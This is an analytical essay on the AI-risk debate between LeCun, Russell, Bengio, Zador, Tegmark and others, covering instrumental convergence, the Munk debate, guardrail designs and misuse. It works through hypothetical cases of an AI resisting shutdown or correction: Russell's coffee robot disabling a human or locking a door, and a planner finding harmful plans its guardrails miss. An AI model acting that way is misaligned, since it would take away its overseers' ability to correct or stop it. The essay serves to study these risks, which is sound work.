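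Her view is also less comforting than it first appears, because if a machine's goals grow out of its upbringing, its makers can't be sure of getting good ones, just as parents can't. It weakens LeCun's reply to Russell on Facebook a few weeks earlier that designers would write safeguards into the machine's objective.

### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun posted the *Terminator* essay on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. A commenter, Elliot Olds, argued from instrumental convergence, which Bostrom had claimed in 2012 holds for a wide range of goals and situations. Olds wrote that an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown simply because shutdown would interfere with that goal.

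Russell restated his coffee-robot example as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between situations and earn rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would act. He added that LeCun's side couldn't answer this because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

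A short calculation confirms it. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and *p* is the chance that the human will switch it off first. Let *c* be the cost, measured by the robot's own objective, of disabling the human. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect 1 − *p*. If it disables the human, it will certainly deliver the coffee but must pay the cost, which leaves 1 − *c*. Disabling the human is the better choice when

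1 − *c* > 1 − *p*, or more simply *p* > *c*.

The objective of Russell's robot assigns no value to the human, so *c* is 0 and the robot presses the button whenever *p* is above 0. If the chance of shutdown is one in a million, pressing the button gains only a millionth of a coffee, but the robot still presses it because it loses nothing by doing so.

### LeCun's five replies

Bengio asked LeCun how he would respond to Russell. LeCun gave five answers:

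1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and people can turn it off.
2. Only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.
3. Only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people could attack it physically.
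5. A second machine designed solely to neutralise the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The safeguards are the heart of his case. In the calculation, adding one means raising *c*:

| Chance of shutdown (*p*) | Cost of disabling the human (*c*) | Leave the human alone | Disable the human | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
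| 1% | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | Disable |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Leave alone |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Disable |
| 60% | 2 | 0.4 | −1 | Leave alone |

A penalty of 1 or more protects the human whatever the chance of shutdown, because the robot can never gain more than one coffee. LeCun compared leaving out such penalties to building cars without brakes. He said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them moronic objectives. He concedes that a robot without safeguards would be dangerous, but disputes that anyone would build one.

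The point about the delivered coffee is also correct, since a robot that has collected its whole reward has nothing left to protect. But it doesn't apply when a human tries to switch the robot off before it has delivered the coffee. It also assumes that the robot knows it has finished. Bostrom considered an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that it had really made 32. Each check helps less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and no other action serves the goal better, the agent never has a reason to stop.

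Bostrom also argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, which gives it a reason to stop designers from adding new terms to its objective later. An engineer who comes to reprogram the robot to make tea threatens its coffee goal as much as one who comes to switch it off, so *p* has to include both. To keep the robot correctable, designers would also have to penalize it for interfering with its own correction.

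### Retaliation and the locked door

Zador questioned whether switching off the human would be the best solution. He argued that humans might retaliate or build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots. LeCun's points about physical attack and a second machine also imply some chance, *r*, that attacking the human will prevent the robot from delivering the coffee. Disabling the human then yields 1 − *r* − *c*, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *r* + *c*. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown and a 5 percent chance of effective retaliation, even a robot with no safeguards would leave the human alone.

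But deterrence depends on how capable the robot is. A penalty in its objective stays the same as the robot gets stronger, while *r* shrinks as it gets better at winning or avoiding fights. Bostrom accepted that the presence of similarly powerful agents might be an important qualification to his thesis. LeCun's defence therefore requires the protectors to keep pace with whatever they guard against. His only argument in the thread that they would was the general rule that specialised machines win.

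Russell complained that Zador had changed the example instead of refuting it, which he compared to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He found the idea of armed protectors terrifying. Zador had also suggested that an all-powerful robot would have alternatives to killing, for example putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

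The forcefield also shows a weakness in the safeguards. Suppose the designers set the penalty for harming the human at 2 but set none for locking the kitchen door. If leaving the door open carries a 1 percent chance of shutdown, it is worth 0.99 to the robot, while locking the door is worth 1. The robot therefore locks the door, which complies with its safeguard but keeps the human from reaching the switch. The designers would need to foresee and penalise every such way of preventing shutdown.

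They would also need to set the penalties high enough for every task. If the task is worth 100 instead of 1, disabling the human is the better choice when 100*p* is greater than *c*. A penalty of 0.5 is enough to protect the human when a robot fetching coffee faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown, but it would not be enough for the more valuable task at the same risk.

LeCun also argued against Russell that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, because otherwise animals like orangutans would try to dominate others. Bostrom's paper suggests why the word "drive" is misleading. One wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but many do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. Likewise, the coffee robot needs no separate urge to survive, because it would press the button only to get the coffee.

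### Bengio's summary and what each side granted

The computer scientist Francesca Rossi agreed that aligning machines with human values was still a research challenge, but asked why anyone would build machines without aligning them. Russell replied that people do so all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. He added that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before making it safe enough.

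Bengio then summarised the argument as a question of whether people can handle the misalignment of machines' values. He was afraid this wasn't certain, but thought it reasonable to expect that people would be able to in the future. He wondered whether LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of success while Russell was not, though neither LeCun nor Zador had given such a figure. If Bengio guessed right, the dispute was partly about how much risk is acceptable, and better engineering arguments wouldn't resolve that part.

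Zador agreed with much of the summary, including that alignment is important and unsolved, though he still considered killer robots a distraction from more serious problems. He also conceded a little about the coffee robot, comparing its behaviour to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638. "Yes, it is a solution," he wrote, but not a natural, likely or good one. This falls short of Russell's claim, because in his example pressing the button is strictly better than leaving the human alone, whereas every pair that adds up to 4 solves Zador's equation equally well. Unless the robot's objective or training favours natural-looking solutions, nothing would lead it to choose them.

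LeCun had earlier called the dangerous behaviours "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". After Bengio's summary he wrote, "We certainly agree that designing good objectives is hard." He also expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings. His original replies had already allowed for behaviour nobody foresaw, so this was less of a change than it looks. But his case now depended less on getting the objective right at the start and more on correcting it later. He thought machines would be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, while laws and education shape human behaviour only indirectly.

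LeCun's evidence was Facebook, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said the example proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system, but he granted that "fortunately they were able to reset it". Facebook's experience counts against LeCun's claim that only stupid designers would make such a mistake. It supports his claim that people can correct one, but it can't show whether they could correct a machine that was trying to prevent them.

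LeCun also wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity. LeCun's claim is also hard to reconcile with his earlier remarks that society sometimes fails to correct the values of corporations and governments, and that this was a "considerably more immediate existential threat than AI".

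Bengio accepted that people have much more control over machines than over one another. But he thought it hard to deny completely that AI systems might one day be able to stop people from giving them safe objectives. LeCun replied that people could then build equally powerful AI to set those objectives. He compared this arrangement to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to judge what another produces. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a network against a judge that never changes doesn't work.

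Near the end, LeCun listed points he thought he and Russell might agree on. He said that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable, and people must update them whenever bad effects appear. He added that there should be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as adults teach children. He suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective. The transcript contains no answer from Russell, so the list is only LeCun's view of their common ground.

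The argument began with whether a machine needs a survival instinct to resist shutdown, and moved by the end to whether designers can penalise harms they haven't foreseen, or correct the objective in time once those harms appear. In his last comment, Bengio wrote that as systems become more powerful, they can exploit gaps in their objectives more easily and do more damage, which leaves people less warning.

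### Two ways to raise the cost

Russell proposed that designers stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that is uncertain what people value should avoid interfering with parts of the world whose value is unclear to it. In the coffee robot example, such a machine doesn't know *c*. Suppose it assigns a 99 percent chance to disabling a human doing no harm and a 1 percent chance to it doing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units, far more than any coffee is worth, so the machine leaves the human alone. The designers don't have to list the forbidden act, but they do have to build a machine that accounts for the 1 percent chance of harm.

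LeCun wanted designers to write the safeguards themselves and revise them as they learned more, an approach he later developed into a proposal for machines that are safe by design. In 2019 he thought it was too early to work out the details. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for one, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Two weeks later, The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) quoted a similar complaint from a book by Marcus and Ernest Davis, that the robots of the day struggled to turn doorknobs. Russell had already replied that we can see a fixed objective would be a problem without knowing how a future system will achieve it more successfully.

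LeCun later repeated the claim he had made in his essay. Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* quotes an interview in which LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta (formerly Facebook), said that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate". Russell could accept that statement, since his coffee robot has no such desire.

### Turner's review

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically when the thread appeared. He later reviewed the thread for LessWrong, an online forum, and called it "really, really confused". He didn't think people had significantly changed their minds. He thought the participants should have first agreed on an environment that represented the real world and stated what objectives they thought an AI might have. Then they should have debated how likely it was that seeking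 power would be the best policy, or that a system would learn to seek it.

Russell showed that one goal gives a machine reason to resist shutdown in a small invented world, and LeCun replied that a different goal wouldn't. Both can be right, because Russell's example shows that a goal can have this effect, but the general claim is about how many goals do.

Turner and his colleagues addressed that question in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which lists the Facebook thread among its references. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), sets out the result that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reproduces an environment in which an agent can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state that it never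 leaves. In a simplified version, the agent picks one of the three permanently, and every ranking of them is equally likely. Shutdown is then the best choice in a third of cases. With 99 rooms, it would be the best choice in one case out of a hundred.

However, Turner himself credited LeCun and Zador's essay with the good point that people choose an AI's objective, rather than picking it at random, and might choose one that doesn't reward seeking power. If they choose carefully, it matters little that most other possible goals would be dangerous, unless they can't reliably give a system the goal they chose.

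Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and his colleagues conjecture that agents who value the distant future almost as much as the present will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that they give no extended argument for this conjecture, although the case for catastrophe depends on it.

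Turner has since added a warning to his review that he now considers it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying a system's goals. Rewards during training change a system's internal workings, but the resulting system need not pursue reward. The coffee calculation describes a robot that maximises its objective perfectly, and only experiments on real systems can show how closely a trained machine resembles that robot.

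## From "machines will have no dangerous drives" to "safe machines will be engineered"

In 2019 LeCun gave Russell two reasons not to fear intelligent machines. They would have no urge to dominate, because they hadn't evolved as animals do, and competent designers would build safeguards into their goals. LeCun still uses both arguments, but he now relies mainly on the one about safeguards. That argument concedes more to the other side, because it implies that machines without safeguards could be dangerous.

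LeCun's harshest statements reject only the existential threat, although opponents sometimes hear skeptics as claiming that AI can't be dangerous. Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) that LeCun called such a threat "preposterously ridiculous". In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he allows that getting AI safety slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and aeroplanes have, but denies that it will wipe out humanity. Mitchell told an interviewer in June 2023 that today's systems have no desires or agency of their own, but that "you never know what's going to happen far in the future".

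### LeCun's case before the debate

Rudyard Griffiths recorded that interview and three others with the speakers before the Munk debate, and The Hub (2023) published all four. LeCun told him that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said people struggle to imagine safe human-level AI because nobody has invented the kind of system that could reach that level. Asking how to make it safe was "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". Nobody in 1930 could have shown that turbojets would turn out safe, so the comparison gives more reason to be patient than to be confident that AI will be safe.

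LeCun expected engineers to start with machines much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) where they could be stopped at any time, and gradually make them smarter. He also repeated his point about drives, which had relied on the absence of natural selection, and added that people would "build machines to be subservient to us", which makes obedience something engineers have to achieve.

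If safe AI proved impossible, LeCun said, "we're just not going to build it". He cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, which people abandoned as too dangerous. He thought only people with bad intentions would have an incentive to build dangerous machines, because customers wouldn't want them. But Tegmark, in his own interview, said that companies under commercial pressure had connected powerful systems to the internet and taught them to write code, despite years of warnings from researchers against doing either. LeCun's examples also involve dangers that everyone could see in advance, whereas an AI system with a hidden flaw might sell very well.

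Griffiths asked each speaker which of the other side's arguments was most credible. LeCun chose the question of how to design AI for safety. He said that current large language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another, "are intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who believed making them bigger would lead to human-level intelligence should expect the result to be unsafe too. LeCun didn't believe that bigger models would reach that level, because he thought they lacked essential components, and he bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years.

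LeCun concedes that the most popular approach to advanced AI would be dangerous if it worked. His reassurance therefore depends on that approach failing, or on people abandoning it in time. He said he had thought of a safer design, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A moment later he added, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

Mitchell answered the same question by saying that the only plausible scenario was people using AI to do harm, though she doubted that AI would give them a new way to destroy humanity. Tegmark and Bengio didn't name a skeptical argument they found persuasive. Tegmark said it was encouraging that prominent researchers and company heads now acknowledged the risk, and Bengio said regulation and research could reduce it. But Bengio had already granted several points that skeptics often make. He didn't think GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model,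 was dangerous by itself. He also said he didn't know when superhuman AI would arrive, and that there were "lots of scenarios that we don't fully understand".

### On stage in Toronto

The four met on 22 June 2023 before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates. Tegmark and Bengio defended the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it. The table draws on Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary of the recording, so it gives only the gist of what they said.

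| Speaker | Main argument | What the speaker granted |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Technology can do ever more damage, and superhuman AI would be too powerful to make safe by trial and error | The debate was not about whether extinction was certain |
| Bengio | Machines as smart as people may arrive within a few years to a few decades, and people could misuse them or lose control of them | Current systems reason badly, and researchers may not fix this soon |
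| LeCun | Engineers can control AI with objectives and safety constraints, and can test each version before building a smarter one | Nobody can disprove the disaster scenarios, and current systems may be uncontrollable |
| Mitchell | Predictions of extinction are speculation without scientific evidence | Human-level machines are possible in principle, and AI already carries real risks |

Tegmark described three routes to disaster. People might give a superhuman system goals that don't quite match their own, much as humans have wiped out other species while pursuing something else. Someone might deliberately use such a system to kill. Or companies, armies and governments that handed decisions to AI might outcompete those that didn't, until people had given away control without anyone intending it. LeCun's argument doesn't apply to the third route, which doesn't require machines to have drives.

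Mitchell repeated her 2019 objection that a machine smarter than people would have common sense, and considered it senseless to give unchecked power to a machine without it. She also said that predictions of superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s had been wrong. She responded to the competition scenario by arguing that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency, and that it wasn't clear AI would make companies perform better.

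LeCun said the danger was negligible because superhuman AI wouldn't appear suddenly. Engineers would first build something about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved, and move on only when it did. Tegmark had argued in his opening that this approach suits less powerful technologies. Trial and error works only if the errors are survivable, and the two men disagreed about whether they would be.

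The two sides were close together on a literal reading of the motion. *Munk Debate on AI*, a commentary on the event, quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". Both statements can be true. One of the skeptics, apparently Mitchell, also declined to say the probability was zero. None of this was clearly a concession, because LeCun had allowed for unforeseen bad behaviour in 2019 and Mitchell had never claimed to know the distant future.

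At the start, 92 percent of the audience said they might change their minds, but few did. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing towards the skeptics, who won under the rules although about 64 percent of voters still supported the motion. The voting system failed at the end of the evening and the organisers collected votes by email, so such a small change might only reflect who replied.

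Listeners also disagreed about which side had argued better. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, found the case for an existential threat largely speculative and complained that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism for extinction. The complaint is fair for his opening, which named routes to disaster without showing how a system would move from one step to the next. But LeCun didn't explain in any detail how his safeguards would work either.

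### Whether a solution implies a problem

In his rebuttal, Bengio used LeCun's optimism as an argument for the motion. According to Video Highlight's summary, he said that anyone who proposes a way to make AI safe has acknowledged that there is a problem.

An alignment researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark later compared the two positions to two views of fire. An outside observer who takes the fire department for granted can say that fires hardly ever spread through whole cities. The fire chief agrees, but has to run the department and knows that fire engines and building codes are what stop fires from spreading, so the chief sees a citywide fire as a serious danger and a constant concern.

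Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if nobody works on safety, and a 0.1 percent chance if people do all the safety work they are likely to do. A skeptic could call the risk 0.1 percent and an opponent could call it 20 percent, and they would disagree only about whether the estimate should assume that work gets done. The low figure would also become wrong if enough people concluded from it that safety work is unnecessary.

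LeCun described making AI safe as a "difficult, arduous engineering project", and expected companies to do it for the same reason that aircraft makers make their planes safe. Bengio doubted this, pointing out that fossil fuel companies had hidden the damage they caused because it was profitable. He wanted governments to narrow the gap between what companies aim for and what society needs. Both men accept that somebody has to make AI safe, so their dispute is largely about whether ordinary commercial and professional incentives will be enough.

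Another speaker, apparently Tegmark, compared the debaters to people in a boat. Bengio warns that there may be a waterfall ahead, Mitchell doubts that there is one, and LeCun expects to find a solution when the boat gets closer. On this account, Mitchell disagrees with Bengio about whether dangerous AI is coming in the foreseeable future, and LeCun disagrees with him about whether engineers will be ready for it.

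The researcher with the fire comparison thought the speakers had also changed the subject in other ways. They argued about how soon superhuman AI would arrive and whether language models could lead to it, although the motion set no date and named no technology. Everyone would call a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123 an existential threat. All four speakers and the moderator also drifted from whether a threat exists to what governments should do about it, though a person can think alcoholism is a terrible problem without wanting Prohibition back. LeCun used part of his opening to argue for open-source AI, and the other side wanted companies to prove that powerful systems were safe before releasing them.

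His remaining complaints were about rhetoric. He said both sides chose arguments partly for the mood they created, which may win debates but doesn't help anyone find the truth. He also objected that Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes the motion is false, which she had to show.

### How LeCun's design would work

LeCun calls his unbuilt solution objective-driven AI. At its centre is a world model, a part of the system that has learned how the world behaves. Its role, he said in a lecture reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, is to predict "what the outcome of a series of actions is going to be". The system would then choose what to do in four steps:

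1. The planner proposes a series of actions.
2. The world model predicts what will happen if the system carries them out.
3. An objective scores how well the predicted outcome achieves the goal people have set, and guardrails rule the plan out if the outcome is forbidden.
4. The planner repeats this for many other plans and carries out the best one that the guardrails allow.

Imagine a warehouse robot that has to deliver a box quickly while a worker stands in the aisle. Its only guardrail forbids any plan the robot predicts will injure someone.

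| Plan | Predicted time | Predicted injury | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight down the aisle | 20 seconds | Yes | Forbidden |
| Take the next aisle | 35 seconds | No | Chosen |
| Wait for the worker to leave | 60 seconds | No | Allowed, but slower |

The advantage of a strict guardrail over the penalties in the coffee-robot example is that no task is valuable enough to outweigh it. Here the robot rejects the first plan however urgent the delivery is, because it never weighs an injury against the value of the delivery. In effect, the guardrail gives a forbidden outcome an infinite penalty.

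LeCun contrasts this with language models in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), the transcript of a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. A language model's only objective comes from the user's prompt, which LeCun calls a "very weak specification" because how the model responds depends entirely on its training. The model also uses the same amount of computation for every word, whereas his system would search for an answer and could search longer when the problem was hard. His system would also predict the results of its actions before acting, which would give engineers a place to put a guardrail.

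LeCun and his colleagues have built some of the parts. His proposed world model, called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), predicts an abstract description of a video rather than every pixel, leaving out details nobody could foresee, such as the texture of a carpet it hasn't seen. *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of a paper on one version, V-JEPA 2, which its developers trained further on less than 62 hours of robot video. They then used it to control robot arms in two laboratories. Given a picture of the desired result, it planned how to pick up and place objects, without any training data from robots in those laboratories. This is evidence that the world model and the planner can work together on simple tasks, but it doesn't test whether guardrails would restrain a machine capable enough to threaten anyone.

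### What could get past the guardrails

The alignment researcher quoted above thinks LeCun's confidence in this design is probably the biggest reason they disagree. The researcher expects the design to produce human-level machines that pursue their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity", and believes that if LeCun accepted this, many of his other arguments would fail too. LeCun says, for example, that good people will use powerful AI to stop bad people who have it, but they can't do that if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that does what good people want.

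The warehouse example shows how such a design might fail. Suppose the robot could also save time by pushing a heavy shelf out of its way, which would take only 15 seconds. The shelf will fall on the worker a minute later, but the world model doesn't predict this. The guardrail rules out only actions that the robot predicts will cause injury, so the robot pushes the shelf without violating it.

Better predictions would solve that problem, but the guardrail would still need a way to identify which of the world model's abstract descriptions of the future include an injury. Engineers can write a rule against collisions, but would find it much harder to write one against deceiving people or gaining power over them. If they train the guardrail on examples instead, goal misgeneralization may recur, because the guardrail may learn a rule that fits all the examples but fails in new situations.

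A guardrail's small errors become more dangerous as a planner searches through more plans. Suppose a guardrail detects 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful plans. A planner that considers ten harmful plans has only about a one in a thousand chance of finding one that the guardrail misses. A planner that considers a million will find about a hundred. If it rates one of those above every safe plan, it will choose it. A more capable planner therefore needs a more accurate guardrail, even if the machine has no desire to escape.

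LeCun has come closest to answering this by admitting that the guardrails are unfinished. In his conversation with Thompson in July 2025, he said that the design would be "safe by construction", because the system could do nothing except pursue its objective within its guardrails. He added that designing or training objectives and guardrails that prevent intrinsically dangerous behaviour was "not a solved problem", but not an infeasible one either. So "safe by construction" means only that the system obeys its guardrails, which may not forbid the right things. He expected to have time to work on this, because engineers would start with machines as intelligent as a rat or a cat.

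He also compared the chance that an AI system would endanger at least some people with the chance that "the next jetliner you fly on will blow up". Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries, while AI had almost no regulation. LeCun replied that AI systems for medical diagnosis or driving assistance go through testing and government approval, and that chatbots didn't because their risk of causing major harm was small. This answers Thompson's objection for existing products, but the jetliner comparison works for human-level AI only if somebody tests it as strictly as aircraft.

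The comparison also has an arithmetic problem if LeCun meant the risk from each system. If ten million independent AI systems each have a one-in-ten-million chance of failing disastrously, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 percent. Airlines can tolerate similar odds because a crash kills the people on one aircraft and investigators learn from it. Whether AI developers could do the same depends on whether one failure would stay as contained as a crash, which Tegmark and LeCun had disagreed about in Toronto.

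### Goals or no goals

LeCun had left Meta by the time of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). He wrote a post attacking a proposal for safer AI that Bengio had made at the summit. The blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces the post.

Bengio calls his proposal Scientist AI. By LeCun's account, Bengio said that AI systems should be modelled on idealised human scientists and make predictions without having any goal. Goals might bias a system in dangerous ways by giving it drives and desires. The underlying worry is instrumental convergence. Bengio told The Hub in 2023 that a system that has to survive to reach its goal may also need to control its surroundings, including people. A pure predictor asked what would happen after it was switched off should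 answer as accurately as it could, and would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

"I completely disagree with the whole premise," LeCun wrote. He thought no system could do anything useful without an objective. He recommended "the exact opposite", namely systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails they must obey.

Bengio and LeCun were partly using "objective" in different senses. A weather model's training objective is to forecast accurately, but the model doesn't try to change the weather. Bengio's scientist could have such an objective and still have no goals for the world. LeCun's own design includes a similar component, a world model that only predicts, and the system starts pursuing goals when engineers connect that model to a planner.

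That connection is also a difficulty for Bengio. Anyone with a good enough predictor could use it to forecast the results of a thousand possible actions, carry out the most profitable one and repeat. This would create an agent with a goal and LeCun's architecture, but it would have guardrails only if its owner added them. On the other hand, a predictor with no goal of its own could check another system's plans for danger, which would help with the part of LeCun's design that he calls unsolved. The proposals are more compatible than his post suggests.

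In the post, LeCun said he agreed with Bengio that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe". He didn't give Bengio's reasons, but his own is that the models have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text they've been trained on". He had already used the phrase "intrinsically unsafe" in 2023, so this wasn't a new concession.

LeCun's explanation, however, weakens his argument that machines lack our drive to dominate because evolution never shaped them. Evolution did shape the people whose writing language models imitate. He doesn't say that the models have picked up an urge for power, but if imitating people is enough to make a machine unsafe, then a machine isn't safe just because it never evolved. His remaining argument covers only one kind of machine, whose guardrails nobody has finished designing.

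## Misuse by people: a danger both sides accept, at different sizes

LeCun's guardrails are meant for machines whose owners have good intentions. If an owner wants to kill people, a machine that pursues its owner's goals is part of the danger. Skeptics concede the danger of misuse more readily than any other, because they can accept it without believing that machines will ever resist shutdown or seek power.

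Almost nobody in the debate denies that people will use AI to do harm. Skeptics accept only in part that AI adds to what a malicious person could already do, and most of them reject the claim that the added harm could be existential.

### What skeptics granted, and the limits they set

Marcus went furthest in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, which in late March 2023 urged people to think much more about what criminals and terrorists might do with language models. He thought AI-assisted terrorism could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of pathogens worse than Covid, and that this could kill many people and leave civilization "utterly disrupted", though perhaps without wiping out humanity. He had no idea how likely this was, except that "it's not 0%". He thought the danger depended less on intelligence than on power, since an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

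Some readers wondered whether he had changed sides. He answered that his beliefs hadn't changed and that he still thought language models had little to do with artificial general intelligence, so he conceded nothing by the tests used here. That June he told AFP that he wasn't very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough.

Mitchell considered misuse the only plausible route to disaster, but she told The Hub in June 2023 that an attack would have to get through every layer of protection that society's institutions and technologies provide. She also expected governments to manage AI as they had managed genetic engineering.

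When asked about bad actors in the same series of interviews, LeCun said, "yeah, sure, that's a danger", and traced it back to the first proto-human who picked up a bone. He argued that the danger is limited because good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" and will therefore have more powerful AI. As evidence, he said that social media companies already rely heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

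He gave more detail in an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024. Citing a study by the research organisation RAND, he said current systems didn't make it easier to devise a bioweapon, because they only repeated roughly what was in their training data, which anyone could find with Google. But he added that "future systems are a different story". He relied on good people staying ahead to guard against misuse of those systems, so that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", much as societies have police and armies.

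The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force and would lose it if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons anyway, and that guns were a much bigger danger to them than AI. The comparison doesn't help him much, because lone gunmen still kill many people even though American police are more numerous and better armed.

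Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, that "the risk of bioweapons is real" and that bioterrorists would probably find some use for language models. But they thought this made bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that existing defences, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, would also work against attackers who use AI. They left military AI out of their analysis, so they took no position on what states might do with it in war.

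Bengio and Tegmark set no such limits. Bengio told The Hub that once AI smarter than people was easy to obtain, it was "almost certain" that someone would give it instructions that could cause a major catastrophe. Tegmark pointed to mass shooters, who already want to kill as many people as they can.

### Whether defenders stay ahead

LeCun's confidence rests on the claim that defenders have the advantage over attackers, and software is the best case for it. A company can run an AI system over its own code, find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to every customer. An attacker who later runs the same system can no longer exploit that flaw. The company also has the advantage of seeing inside its own product.

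Something similar happened with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and although anyone could download them, people came to use them mainly for defence.

Defenders win only if they get the tool no later than attackers do, a fix exists, and the fix reaches vulnerable systems before the attack does. Having more people and money helps defenders get the tool early, but it doesn't guarantee that a small hospital will install the fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* accepts that AI will improve defence, but warns that organisations often neglect good practices they already know about. It also attributes the small number of attacks on critical infrastructure to restraint by the states capable of them. If that is right, the small number of attacks is weak evidence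 of strong defences, and AI could give the same abilities to groups with no reason for restraint.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since accepted much of this. On 6 May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson published an essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which praised their work but asked what would follow if it was wrong. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their best-known argument is that organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. In the reply, they explained that this delay offers no protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

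They also recalled that attackers had such an advantage in the early years of the internet that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They wrote that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be "at real risk".

In 2025 the two wrote that restricting AI's ability to find software flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed. In 2026 they treated such a change as a serious possibility and accepted that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". That is the closest any of these skeptics came to a concession about misuse. They still thought restrictions would gain only a few months, because open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones, and they wanted governments to use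 that time to strengthen defences.

By their account, Thompson's main worry was that AI develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee. That is a problem for a strategy of preparing defences, because people can't prepare for an ability they don't know a model has.

### When the defence has to be manufactured

The argument is weakest for a pathogen that spreads faster than people can deploy a defence. A social media company can delete a post within minutes of finding it, but a good AI can only fight a virus through laboratories, factories and clinics.

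Suppose an outbreak starts with one case, cases double every five days, and a vaccine takes, optimistically, 30 days to design and 70 to test, manufacture and deliver. After those 100 days, cases have doubled 20 times, to about a million. If AI cut the design time to zero, they would double only 14 times, to about 16,000. That is far fewer cases, but the outbreak would still be growing, and even a perfect designer couldn't shorten the other 70 days without help from the people who run the trials and factories.

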